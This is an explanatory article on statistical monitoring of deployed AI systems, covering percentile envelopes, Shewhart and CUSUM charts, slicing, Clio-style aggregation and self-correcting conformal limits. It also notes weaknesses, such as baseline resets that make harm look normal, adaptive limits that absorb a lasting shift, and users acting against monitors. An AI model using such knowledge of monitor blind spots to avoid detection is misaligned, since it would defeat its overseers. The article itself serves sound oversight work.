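# Monitoring deployed AI systems with percentile baselines and changepoint detection

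## What is monitored and what "normal" means

Monitoring a deployed AI system means taking measurements while people use it and comparing them with measurements from an earlier period. Developers test a model before release, but mostly in controlled settings, and its behaviour can change with real users, new documents or software updates. Ordinary software monitoring records whether the service is up, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error, but an AI system can pass all of these checks while its answers get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, calls these cases silent failures because the system stays available and returns technically valid responses.

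In most deployments, nobody can grade the system's answers in time. When a support assistant replies to a customer's question about a refund, there is no answer key to check the reply against. A person could read the conversation and judge it, but not 12,000 conversations a day. Monitoring therefore addresses an easier question. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this as a move from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" Answering the second question requires only a record of past behaviour and a rule for deciding when current behaviour no longer resembles it.

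### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose a customer-support assistant handles 500 conversations an hour and refuses 2% of them, for instance when a customer asks for someone else's account details. It averages 10 refusals an hour, but the count varies even when nothing about the assistant or its users changes. If each conversation independently has a 2% chance of ending in a refusal, the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) is the square root of 500 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.1, so hours with 7 or 13 refusals are ordinary. Real traffic also varies in volume, with quiet nights and busy Mondays.

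The hourly refusal count is a *monitored series*, meaning one number recorded at regular intervals from a deployed system. The *baseline* is the past data used to represent normal behaviour, together with the summary computed from them. Suppose the operator keeps the counts from the last 1,000 hours, about six weeks. The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of those hours do not exceed, and the 1st percentile is the value that 99% do not fall below. For this assistant, they are about 18 and 4. The range from 4 to 18 is the *percentile envelope*, and an hour outside it, such as one with 3 or 19 refusals, is an *exceedance*.

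With this envelope, an unchanged assistant produces an exceedance by chance in about 1.6% of hours, so an operator who treats every exceedance as an alarm gets a false alarm every 61 hours on average. This average wait for a false alarm on unchanged data is the *average run length*. The *detection delay* is the time between a real change and the first alarm after it. If the provider alters the model at 14:00 and the first alarm comes at 20:00, the delay is six hours. Widening the envelope lengthens both, so the operator gets fewer false alarms but detects real changes later.

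The operator must also decide whether the baseline moves. A *rolling window* covers the most recent data, say the last six weeks. A *fixed reference* is a baseline that someone has reviewed and that stays the same until someone replaces it. If the refusal share rises gradually from 2% to 3% over ten months, the rolling envelope rises with it, and hardly any hour looks unusual. Against a reference frozen in the first month, the rise is easy to see, but so are harmless shifts in what customers ask about.

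Either kind takes time to fill, and changes can occur in the meantime. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of long conversations with language models, describes one monitor that could not raise an alarm before turn 40 because it needed the earlier turns to fill its window and warm up. The researchers' first scheduled change came at turn 34.

### One odd hour and a lasting change

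Suppose the assistant refuses 22 conversations between 15:00 and 16:00, then 11 in the next hour and 9 in the one after. The spike was temporary, perhaps caused by one user repeating the same forbidden request a dozen times. Suppose instead that the hourly counts from 15:00 onwards are 16, 13, 17, 12, 15, 19 and 14. Only one of these values is outside the envelope, but the average has risen from 10 to about 15. If the counts don't return to their earlier level on their own, 15:00 is a *changepoint*, the moment after which the series follows a different distribution.

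Single exceedances are a poor way to detect a change of this size. At a refusal share of 3%, about 82% of hours still fall between 4 and 18. The first exceedance takes five or six hours to appear on average, and it looks just like a chance one. The order of the values is more informative. The probability that seven given consecutive hours all lie above 10 is about 0.2% for an unchanged assistant and about 43% after the shift to 3%.

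Manufacturers faced the same problem a century ago. Around 1920 Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, learned that readjusting a process after every departure from the average can make the output more variable. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company gave the problem to Shewhart, a physicist on its staff. His solution, in 1924, was the control chart, which plots measurements in order of time, with a centre line at the average and a limit on either side. The trade magazine Quality Digest notes that the first chart tracked a proportion. A refusal share is also a proportion. Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) distinguished chance causes, the variation built into a process, from assignable causes, which someone can find and remove. A point outside the limits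 is a reason to look for an assignable cause.

Shewhart set the limits three standard deviations from the average. He defended this from experience, as a rough economic balance between investigating false alarms and missing real trouble. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, part of an online handbook from the US standards agency, states that when data follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, a point falls outside the limits by chance with probability 0.0027, so the average run length is about 371 points. The assistant's refusal counts have a slightly longer upper tail, so with three-sigma limits at 0.6 and 19.4, the average run length drops to roughly 316 hours, or 13 days.

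The British Standards Institution adopted the chart in 1935 but set the limits by probability instead, with a 0.001 chance of crossing each outer limit. The percentile envelope is closer to this version. Shewhart objected that probability limits depend on the mathematical form one assumes for the variation. An envelope taken directly from past data avoids that assumption but needs much more data.

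In 1941 Shewhart recommended that engineers detect lasting changes by looking for runs, such as seven or more consecutive points on one side of the centre line. E. S. Page's "Continuous Inspection Schemes" (1954), which Xie cites among the classical works on online changepoint detection, proposed adding up small departures as they arrive and raising an alarm when the sum grows too large. According to NIST, these cumulative-sum charts do better than Shewhart's on shifts of two standard deviations or less. The assistant's move from 10 refusals to 15 is within that range, at 1.6 standard deviations.

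A rolling window changes the control limits every hour, which conflicts with factory practice. The NIST handbook advises engineers not to change the limits without a compelling reason, since frequent changes "would negate any usefulness" of comparing present with past. The justification for a rolling window is that a factory chooses its own raw material, whereas the users of an AI system can submit whatever they like. Xie points to work on systems of several AI agents where fixed baselines may be inadequate for a similar reason. But this justification has limits, as the ten-month creep in refusals shows.

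### Unusual is not harmful, and usual is not safe

An alarm shows that a number has changed, but the change may be harmless. For example, if a retailer starts selling a new phone and customers ask the assistant to unlock second-hand ones, refusals may double even though every refusal is correct. To find out whether a change matters, someone has to look at the effects of the assistant's answers. Naveed and colleagues assign that judgement to the application and business side of a system, where operators can observe whether users completed their tasks and whether anyone was harmed.

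The opposite error is easier to miss. If the assistant has quoted the wrong refund period since launch, the mistake is part of the baseline and won't show up as a change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports a decline that began with the first turn of the conversation, before any reference period, so the data meant to define normal behaviour already included it. In quality engineering, a process that is "in control" is statistically predictable but, as NIST explains, may still run at an unacceptable level. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the baseline conversations and judge whether they are acceptable before anyone treats the baseline as a standard.

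### Who monitors, and by what standard

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what practitioners find difficult about this work. NIST published it in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. (The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. This method can identify the problems people in the field face, but not measure how common each one is, since the participants were not a random sample and nobody audited their systems.

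Who should do the monitoring was one of the open questions, because each candidate has access to different information about the system. The model provider, the company that trains and serves the model, handles the requests and answers on its own servers, has a record of every model change and can inspect the model's internals. But it often knows little about what happens to the answers afterward. Bommasani and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, point out that developers don't learn how customers use a model unless those customers track their use and share the information, which privacy commitments may forbid.

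A business that buys access, such as the operator of the support assistant, can by contrast see its own conversations, complaints and refunds, but it may discover a change in the underlying model only through the effects. Workshop participants complained about having to keep up with vendors' rapid releases.

Hospitals also buy AI systems, but they get feedback more slowly. It may take weeks for a biopsy to show whether software was right to flag a scan. Dolin and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that such confirmed outcomes are often late, expensive or missing. Naveed and colleagues describe an earlier review of healthcare AI, by Andersen and colleagues, which found little empirical evidence or practical guidance on monitoring performance.

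An outside auditor may have access only to the public interface. The auditor cannot observe users' traffic, but can repeatedly send the same test prompt, called a *probe*, and compare the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes doing this once a day for 23 days on 53 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. On 8 of them, it identified a change that lasted at least four days. Such probes can reveal a change in the model, but not what real users ask or whether the new answers serve them.

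None of these parties has a standard to work from. One workshop participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others said it is often unclear what to monitor or what to do about an anomaly. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines and thresholds as a separate gap. A general rule is hard to write partly because the right measurements depend on how the system is used.

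A standard would also have little evidence to build on. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. According to Rao and colleagues, Kemell and colleagues suspect that useful methods already exist in research under other names. Control charts are an obvious candidate, but their record in factories does not show that they work on conversations.

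In the absence of a standard, an operator has to settle the following points, in roughly this order:

1. Choose what to measure, how often, and for which *slices*, meaning parts of the traffic monitored separately, such as one customer or one model version.
2. Collect a baseline, have someone review it, and compute the envelope.
3. Add a test for lasting changes, since exceedances alone are slow to reveal them.
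4. When the test signals a change, decide whether to carry out a *baseline reset*: discard the data from before the changepoint and compute a new envelope from the data after it.
5. Check the monitor itself, by planting known changes and counting false alarms, and agree on who responds when it goes off.

A mistake in the fourth step does the most lasting damage, because resetting the baseline after a harmful change makes the monitor treat the harm as normal. The whole sequence is harder when the model is updated, when traffic has no regular pattern, or when users deliberately act against the monitor.

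## Choosing what to measure

Support conversations have to be turned into numbers before they can be monitored. Xie writes each completed interaction as a triple, Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ), where P is the prompt, including any context the system adds to it, R is the response, and U is the subsequent feedback from the user, a tool or the environment. A function φ turns the triple and the interactions before it into a score Sₜ, and the scores form the time series to monitor. For refusals, the score is 1 when the assistant refuses and 0 when it doesn't, so the sum of an hour's scores is the hourly refusal count. A score that uses earlier interactions could be 1 when a customer asks the same question again within a day, which suggests that the first answer didn't help.

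The same notation shows that a change can come from the responses or the prompts. The responses depend on the model, its rule for picking words, the documents it retrieves and its tools. The prompts depend on the users, who adapt to earlier answers. Xie recommends computing scores from the observable record of prompts and responses and treating the model's internal states as optional, since they differ between models and operators often can't access them. The article is a discussion piece that doesn't test any score on data or propose a universal one, so the operator still has to choose φ.

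The tool that computes the score also makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, detects 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other answers. If 2% of answers are refusals, it flags 0.9 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or 2.8%, of all answers, and about a third of those are not refusals. If the true share doubles to 4%, the flagged share rises to 4.6%, only a 64% increase. Constant error rates like these make the series less sensitive but still usable. Replacing the classifier is worse because it makes the series jump even though the assistant hasn't changed.

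### Usage measures and output measures

Usage measures describe what people send and how much, and output measures describe what the system returns. Some of these measures count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, or tool calls, which are requests from the model to other software, for instance to look up an order. Others use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An operator can compare the average embedding of this hour's answers with that of the baseline and monitor the distance between them as a single number, like any other measure.

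| Measure | What a change can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | An outage, a new customer, an automated script | Whether the answers are any good |
| Tokens per request | Longer documents or conversations, higher costs | Why they became longer |
| Active accounts | Growth, or a surge that comes from only a few accounts | One person behind many accounts |
| Topic shares | New uses, seasonal questions | The quality of the answers |
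| Tool calls per session | Loops, failing tools, longer tasks | Whether the calls achieved anything |
| Answer length | Many changes of model or instructions | A wrong fact in an answer of the usual length |
| Refusal share | A stricter or looser system, new kinds of request | Whether the refusals are correct |
| Classifier scores | More content of a kind that someone has defined | Problems outside the definition |
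| Word frequencies | A new tone, stock phrases, product names | Meaning: "approved" and "not approved" share a word |
| Embedding distance | A broad shift in subject or style, including one nobody expected | What exactly changed |

Classifier scores, seemingly the most direct measure of harm, have errors that cluster by topic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared safety classifiers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a separate rating of how concerning each conversation was. The two correlated at 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A rise in flags could therefore come from more people asking for help with job applications. The comparison is limited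 because the rating treated as correct also came from a Claude model.

A model can also answer questions that no ready-made classifier covers. For the January report of its Economic Index, a series on AI use and the economy, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer fixed questions about anonymised transcripts, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. Duration is also a useful measure for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is working on its own for longer. A baseline for session length would have to allow for that growth.

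### Counts or ratios, and over what interval

For anything that grows with traffic, a ratio is a better series than a count. If Monday's traffic doubles to 1,000 conversations an hour, an unchanged assistant refuses about 20 of them, which is above the envelope of 4 to 18, but the refusal share stays at 2%. However, ratios are noisy when traffic is low. In an hour with 50 conversations, three or more refusals, a share of at least 6%, occur by chance in about one such hour in 13. A ratio can also shift because its denominator changes. If a customer's software starts sending 500 automated test messages an hour and the assistant refuses none of them, the share falls from 2% to 1% even though the assistant treats real customers the same as before. Storing the numerator and denominator separately lets the operator see which one changed.

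The measurement interval determines how small a change can be detected and how quickly. Over five minutes the assistant handles about 42 conversations, and 43% of such intervals contain no refusals, so a lower limit on the count is useless. Over a day it handles 12,000 conversations and refuses about 240, with a standard deviation of 15. A rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 2.5% adds 60 refusals a day, or 3.9 standard deviations, but only 2.5 an hour, or 0.8 standard deviations. However, a burst of 12 extra refusals between 15:00 and 16:00 is too small to notice in the daily total. The simplest solution is to store hourly values and add them up into daily totals, since a daily total can't be split into hours later. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) moved the Economic Index from seven-day samples to continuous daily sampling, which made hourly and daily patterns of use visible.

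### Slices

Suppose one corporate customer accounts for 5% of the assistant's traffic, and a faulty setting doubles its refusal rate from 2% to 4%. The overall refusal rate becomes 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 4%, or 2.1%. This adds half a refusal per hour, while the hourly standard deviation is 3.1. Even the daily total rises by less than one standard deviation. In the customer's own traffic, daily refusals rise from 12 to 24, an increase of 3.5 standard deviations.

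The overall share can also move when no slice has changed. Suppose 10% of traffic is questions about account access, and the assistant refuses 11% of those and 1% of everything else, for an overall share of 2.0%. If account questions grow to 20% of traffic, the overall share rises to 3.0%, even though the refusal rate for each kind of question is the same as before. Some shifts in traffic are predictable. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts politics, public policy and social issues at 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai and elections or voting at 0.51%, and the company expects both to rise as Election Day approaches.

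Every extra slice adds another chance of a false alarm. If an unchanged series falls outside its envelope in 1.6% of intervals, 20 independent slices will produce at least one false alarm in 28% of intervals. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of series. This widens each envelope, so faults in any one slice are harder to detect. It is therefore better to choose slices to which a fault could plausibly be confined, such as a customer, a language or a model version, and to leave out combinations with only a few conversations a day.

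### Live traffic or probes, specific measures or a broad one

Live traffic shows what customers experience, but when answers change, the cause may be the system or the questions. Probes keep the questions fixed, but they cost money and cover only the prompts that someone thought to include. An operator who can afford both can compare them. If refusals rise in live traffic but not on the probes, the first thing to check is whether customers' questions have changed.

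Experiments can help show how specific the measure should be. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from the same prompts, 22,000 texts per model. The models ranged from text-ada-001, the least capable, to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The study computed simple features of each text, such as word count, use of long words, reading ease, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. It also computed four psychological style scores from a dictionary program, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under an older model, GPT-2.

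The researchers compared samples with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For word counts, they calculated the share of texts in each sample that had at most x words, for every length x. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. D responds to changes in the spread or shape of the distribution as well as its average, and the test requires no assumptions about the distribution's form. The researchers concluded that the model had changed if a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time between samples from the same source.

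Complete replacements were easy to detect with several features, including word count and sentiment. In a harder experiment, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and compared pairs of collections in which the successor's share differed by only a few percentage points. The figures below give the percentage of these pairs in which the test detected a difference, with 22,000 texts in each collection.

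| Feature | 10 points apart | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| All features, Bonferroni-corrected | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding, reduced to one number | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading ease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word count did best, and the embedding, the broadest single measure, did much worse. But the successor's texts were much longer, averaging about 284 tokens against 107 for the older model, as calculated from the token totals that Dima and colleagues list. Word count would be far less useful for detecting an update that didn't change the length. Testing all features together did almost as well as word count and didn't require picking the best feature in advance.

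The test fails at one point because, with 22,000 texts on each side, D has to exceed about 0.013, and replacing 1% of the texts can shift it by at most 0.01. The exact percentages are less certain. For one pair of collections that differed by a single point, the test on perplexity gave a p-value of 1.000, which suggests that the two shared most of their texts. Separate samples of live answers would not share texts in this way, so chance variation would make the limits in the table less exact. The support assistant takes 44 hours to produce 22,000 answers, and its customers' questions would vary as well.

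A smaller experiment shows that detecting a change reveals little about its cause. The researchers added a line to the instructions for Meta's Llama 3 70B calling it either the saddest or the happiest model ever, and told it to ignore that line. Across 3,000 book reviews per version, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line and to 0.48 with the happy one. The test distinguished all three versions, but nobody could have inferred the added words from the direction of the shift.

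A reasonable set of measures for the support assistant would be refusal rate, answer length and the share of customers who ask for a human, plus one combined test over many features to catch changes nobody foresaw. Some detectors learn what to measure as the data arrive.

### Measuring use without reading the conversations

Measuring topic shares requires a person or a model to read what customers write. Clio, a system that Tamkin and colleagues built, uses a model. It extracts attributes from each conversation, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. It then computes an embedding of each topic description and groups similar descriptions with k-means, a standard clustering method. Another model call gives each cluster a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy so that analysts can move from a broad topic such as "writing assistance" to narrower ones.

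Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the cluster summaries also omit private details, and a final model check removes any cluster that still contains them. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that rate, a day of the assistant's traffic would have cost about $6.

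Aggregation also reveals patterns that no single conversation contains. Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. The promise that staff see only aggregates applies to research on usage, not to such safety investigations. For these, the company switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and a few authorised employees can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

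Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR run studies with it. Its guidance for them, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), recommends fixed categories rather than clusters for measuring how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a topic's share can change from one week to the next even when usage hasn't. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% on Claude.ai span several topics. A model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option.

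Wording errors of this kind are hard to catch because nobody can check the underlying text. Anthropic had its partners test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

Aggregation hides small groups and rare events by design. If a cluster must include at least 50 accounts, a faulty answer about customs duties that affects 20 customers never appears as its own cluster. A plain tally with no minimum would count those customers, but counts of rare events are noisy over time. In its midterms analysis, Anthropic found requests that violated its election rules in about 0.002% of conversations. In a sample of 250,000, that is about five conversations, and the count would often be three or seven by chance alone.

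Researchers disagree about whether the privacy protections are sufficient. A team from Imperial College London had two weeks to re-identify users from the clusters in the 2026 studies and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz argue in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that layers of heuristic protection are not enough to keep users' data safe. *Urania* (2025) proposes a system with differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Such guarantees generally require adding random noise to the counts, which barely affects a topic with thousands of conversations but may make a count of five unusable.

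### Tags for every record

Slicing works only if each record carries the labels to slice by. The three most important are the model version, the version of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the client, meaning the app, website or program that sent the request. If refusals jump at 14:00 and the system prompt changed at 13:58, these tags reduce the search for a cause to minutes. A complete record also has:

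- the time, and the number of tokens in and out
- the sampling settings, and the versions of the tools and of the document collection
- the customer, language and type of task
- a pseudonymous account identifier, for counting active accounts
- the version of every classifier or question that produced a score
- a mark on probes and staff tests, which would otherwise count as customer traffic.

Operators should record these tags from the first day, because privacy rules may require them to delete the conversations, and nobody can reconstruct a missing tag after that. The model version is the least reliable tag for a business that buys access to a model. As Dima and colleagues point out, providers often update models without notice, so the model can change while its version tag stays the same.

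## Computing the percentile envelope

Once the records are tagged, the operator can compute an envelope for each series in five steps: choose the percentiles, choose the stretch of past data, estimate the percentiles from it, smooth the limits, and add a margin if there are still too many false alarms. This takes only a few lines of code, but the choices matter more than the code because each one involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed changes.

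### Why percentiles

The usual alternative, Shewhart's three-sigma limits, works well when the data follow a normal distribution, but many series from AI systems have a long upper tail. Suppose one small customer's hourly token use follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000. The standard deviation is also 1,000, so the three-sigma limits are −2,000 and 4,000. No hour can fall below the lower limit, because token use cannot be negative. About 1.8% of hours exceed the upper limit, roughly 14 times the share under a normal distribution. The 1st and 99th percentiles are about 10 and 4,600 tokens, with 1% of hours below the first and 1% above the second.

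The refusal count is less skewed, but the percentile and three-sigma limits still differ at the lower end. If an update halves the refusal share to 1%, 26% of hours fall below the percentile limit of 4. Only 0.7% fall below the three-sigma limit of 0.6, because that requires an hour with no refusals.

Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017), in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, tried the three-sigma rule on production data from Twitter. The data were seldom normally distributed and often had several peaks, which inflated the standard deviation by up to 5% and hid some real anomalies. A single extreme value can also distort the mean, whereas the median stays reliable until half the data are bad. They therefore switched to the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the points from their median. They multiplied this deviation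 by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when data are normally distributed.

The 99th percentile is vulnerable to bad data, which need to fill only 1% of the baseline to move it. If a fault made the assistant refuse 60 conversations an hour for 12 of the 1,000 baseline hours, the upper percentile limit would jump from 18 to 60. The mean plus three standard deviations would rise from 19 to about 29, and the median-based limit would stay at about 19. Whoever computes the percentiles therefore has to remove known incidents from the baseline first.

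### How much data a percentile needs

In each series, 2% of normal hours fall outside a 1st-to-99th percentile envelope, or about one every two days. The rate for the refusal count is slightly lower, at 1.6%, because the count takes only whole numbers, so neither limit cuts off exactly 1%. Even so, a third of days contain at least one exceedance when nothing is wrong. The 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles would reduce this to about one exceedance every three weeks, but they take far longer to estimate.

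The chance that one hour stays below the true 99th percentile is 0.99, so the chance that n independent hours all stay below it is 0.99ⁿ. If they all do, even the largest value in the baseline is lower than the limit the operator wants. The chance of this is 18% after one week and drops below 5% after 299 hours, or about 12 days. For the 99.9th percentile, it takes 2,995 hours, or about four months, to drop below 5%.

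An operator also needs to know what false-alarm rate a limit will produce. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that with most anomaly scores, this rate is unclear until the system is running. Conformal methods bound it in advance by comparing a new value with past ones by rank. The operator counts the baseline hours with at least as many refusals as the new hour, adds one, and divides by the number of baseline hours plus one. If 6 of 1,000 baseline hours had 19 refusals or more, a new hour with 19 gets 7/1,001, or 0.7%. Flagging every hour that gets 1% or less produces false alarms in at most 1% of normal hours, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that the hours are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

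That 1% is an average over all the baselines the operator might have collected, and the limit's true exceedance rate can be higher or lower for any particular baseline. For an upper limit with a 1% target, the last column of the table gives the range that contains the true rate for 95% of baselines.

| Window | Hours | Baseline value used as the limit | True exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 168 | Largest | 0.02% to 2.2% |
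| 4 weeks | 672 | 6th largest | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| 26 weeks | 4,368 | 43rd largest | 0.7% to 1.3% |

These figures assume that hours are independent. Neighbouring hours usually resemble each other, so a real baseline holds less information than its length suggests. Four weeks is a sensible minimum for the assistant and includes every weekday four times. A longer window gives steadier limits but keeps data from before the last product launch or model update.

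### Smoothing and margins

A rolling limit jumps when an extreme hour enters the window and again when it leaves. One remedy is to move the limit only a tenth of the way towards its newly computed value each day, which covers half of any change in about a week. Smoothing the series itself is riskier. Moving averages filtered out most of the seasonal anomalies that Hochenbaum and colleagues were looking for in their data.

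Dynatrace's *Auto-adaptive thresholds for anomaly detection* documents a rule its monitoring product uses to set the margin. The software computes the 99th percentile of the last seven days' minute values and adds n times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It repeats the calculation daily. By default, it raises an alarm only if three minutes out of five exceed the threshold. If minutes were independent, that condition would reduce false alarms from one every 100 minutes to about one every four months, even without a margin.

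The 25th and 75th percentiles of the assistant's hourly counts are 8 and 12, so a margin with n = 1 raises the upper limit from 18 to 22. This reduces false exceedances from one every six days to one every five or six months. But if the refusal share rises to 3%, the margin also increases the average wait for the first exceedance from about 6 hours to 33.

The rule would hardly work for refusals if applied to minute values, as documented. The assistant handles about eight conversations a minute and 85% of minutes contain no refusal, so both quartiles are zero, and so is the margin for every n. The threshold is 2 refusals. Even if the refusal share tripled to 6%, the chance of three minutes out of five exceeding that threshold in a given hour would be about 0.1%. The company's example is disk write times, where every minute has a meaningful value. The rule would suit response times or answer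 lengths much better than rare events.

### Hour of day and day of week

The example so far assumes 500 conversations every hour. A real assistant might handle 900 an hour during the day and 100 at night. The refusal share averages 2% both day and night, but it varies much more at night. An envelope computed from all hours together has an upper limit of about 5%, almost entirely because of the night hours. If the daytime share doubled to 4%, only about one daytime hour in 20 would exceed that limit. An envelope computed from daytime hours alone has an upper limit just above 3%, and almost nine in ten daytime hours would exceed it after the same change.

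New Relic's *Anomaly detection* documents another commercial monitoring product, which supports hourly, daily and weekly patterns. The software predicts the next value from one to four weeks of history, giving more weight to recent data, and draws a band around the prediction, measured in standard deviations. It raises an alarm only if the series stays outside the band for a set time. When a query splits a series into groups, such as one per customer, the software starts learning each group from scratch, so a newly defined slice has no usable baseline at first.

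Separate percentiles for each of the 168 hours of the week would need far more history than that. Each hour occurs once a week, so collecting 299 values for "Monday, 09:00" takes almost six years. Separate envelopes for the 24 hours of the day take ten months. Two groups, day and night, take 25 days and are usually the better choice.

The other solution is to remove the pattern first and pool what remains. Hochenbaum and colleagues split each series into a trend, a repeating seasonal component and a remainder, and looked for anomalies only in the remainder. Subtracting the seasonal component is appropriate when the swings have a constant size, but refusal counts also vary more in busy hours, so the operator should subtract the expected count and divide the difference by the count's standard deviation. A night hour with 6 refusals instead of the expected 2 scores 2.9, and a daytime hour with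 36 instead of 18 scores 4.3. All hours can then share one envelope, and four weeks of data are enough. None of this helps with traffic that has no daily or weekly rhythm, such as requests from automated agents.

### A limit that corrects itself

Instead of storing a window, an operator can keep only the current limit and correct it after every hour. Let a be the target exceedance rate and g the step size. After an exceedance, the limit rises by g(1 − a). After any other hour, it falls by g·a. With q for the limit and e equal to 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, this is

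qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + g(eₜ − a).

If the true chance of an exceedance is p, the limit moves by g(p − a) on average, so it fluctuates around the value where p equals a. With a = 1% and g = 1, an hour with 22 refusals raises the limit from 18 to 18.99, and 99 hours without an exceedance bring it back to 18. A second limit with the signs reversed follows the 1st percentile.

The rule comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which applied it to the percentile level. After an exceedance, the method switches to a higher percentile of the recent data, so a run of exceedances can produce an infinite limit. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) avoided this in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* by applying the rule directly to the limit. They usually set g to a tenth of the largest recent value, which would be about 2 for the assistant.

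The rule guarantees an exceedance rate close to a over long periods, with no assumption about how the data arise. Summing the updates over T hours shows that the number of exceedances minus the target number, a·T, equals the net change in the limit divided by g. This change is bounded because the limit falls whenever it is above the largest possible value B, where there are no exceedances, and rises whenever it is below zero, where every hour is an exceedance. The realised exceedance rate therefore differs from a by at most (B + g)/(g·T), which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

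The assistant could in principle refuse all 500 conversations in an hour, so B is 500. With g = 1, the guarantee keeps the realised rate within one percentage point of the target only after 50,100 hours, almost six years. If the count never exceeds 40, it takes 4,100 hours, or nearly six months. Practical results can be much better than the bound. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a 10% target, and the realised rate, averaged over two years, stayed close to the target throughout, even for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They showed detailed results for four of the stocks, which they chose because the non-adaptive method had clearly failed on them.

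These methods were designed for forecasting, where a value outside the predicted range is an error and a return to the target rate is a success. In monitoring, the extra exceedances are the evidence of a change, and the same correction removes them. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculates how much evidence is left. If the whole series shifts upwards by δ and stays there, the rule produces about δ/g extra alarms in total, however long the fault lasts. If the series climbs steadily by c per step, the alarm rate rises by c/g and remains at that level however far the series climbs. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its main argument is the sum of updates given above, which readers can check.

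When the assistant's refusal share rises from 2% to 3%, its 99th percentile rises from 18 to 25, though a limit of 24 comes very close to the 1% target. With g = 1, this rise causes six or seven extra exceedances, most of them in the first few days. If the same rise takes ten months, the six or seven extra exceedances are spread over 7,300 hours, in which the operator expects 73 false ones anyway. The exceedance rate then goes from 1% to only 1.09%, so a rate on target is no evidence that the assistant is unchanged.

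The guarantee also doesn't hold for any particular hour. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that with a constant step the limit never settles, even on unchanging data. It repeatedly falls so low that every value would exceed it and rises so high that none would. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the limit converges to the true percentile. The operator can enlarge the steps again after a suspected change without losing the long-run guarantee, as long as resets are rare enough.

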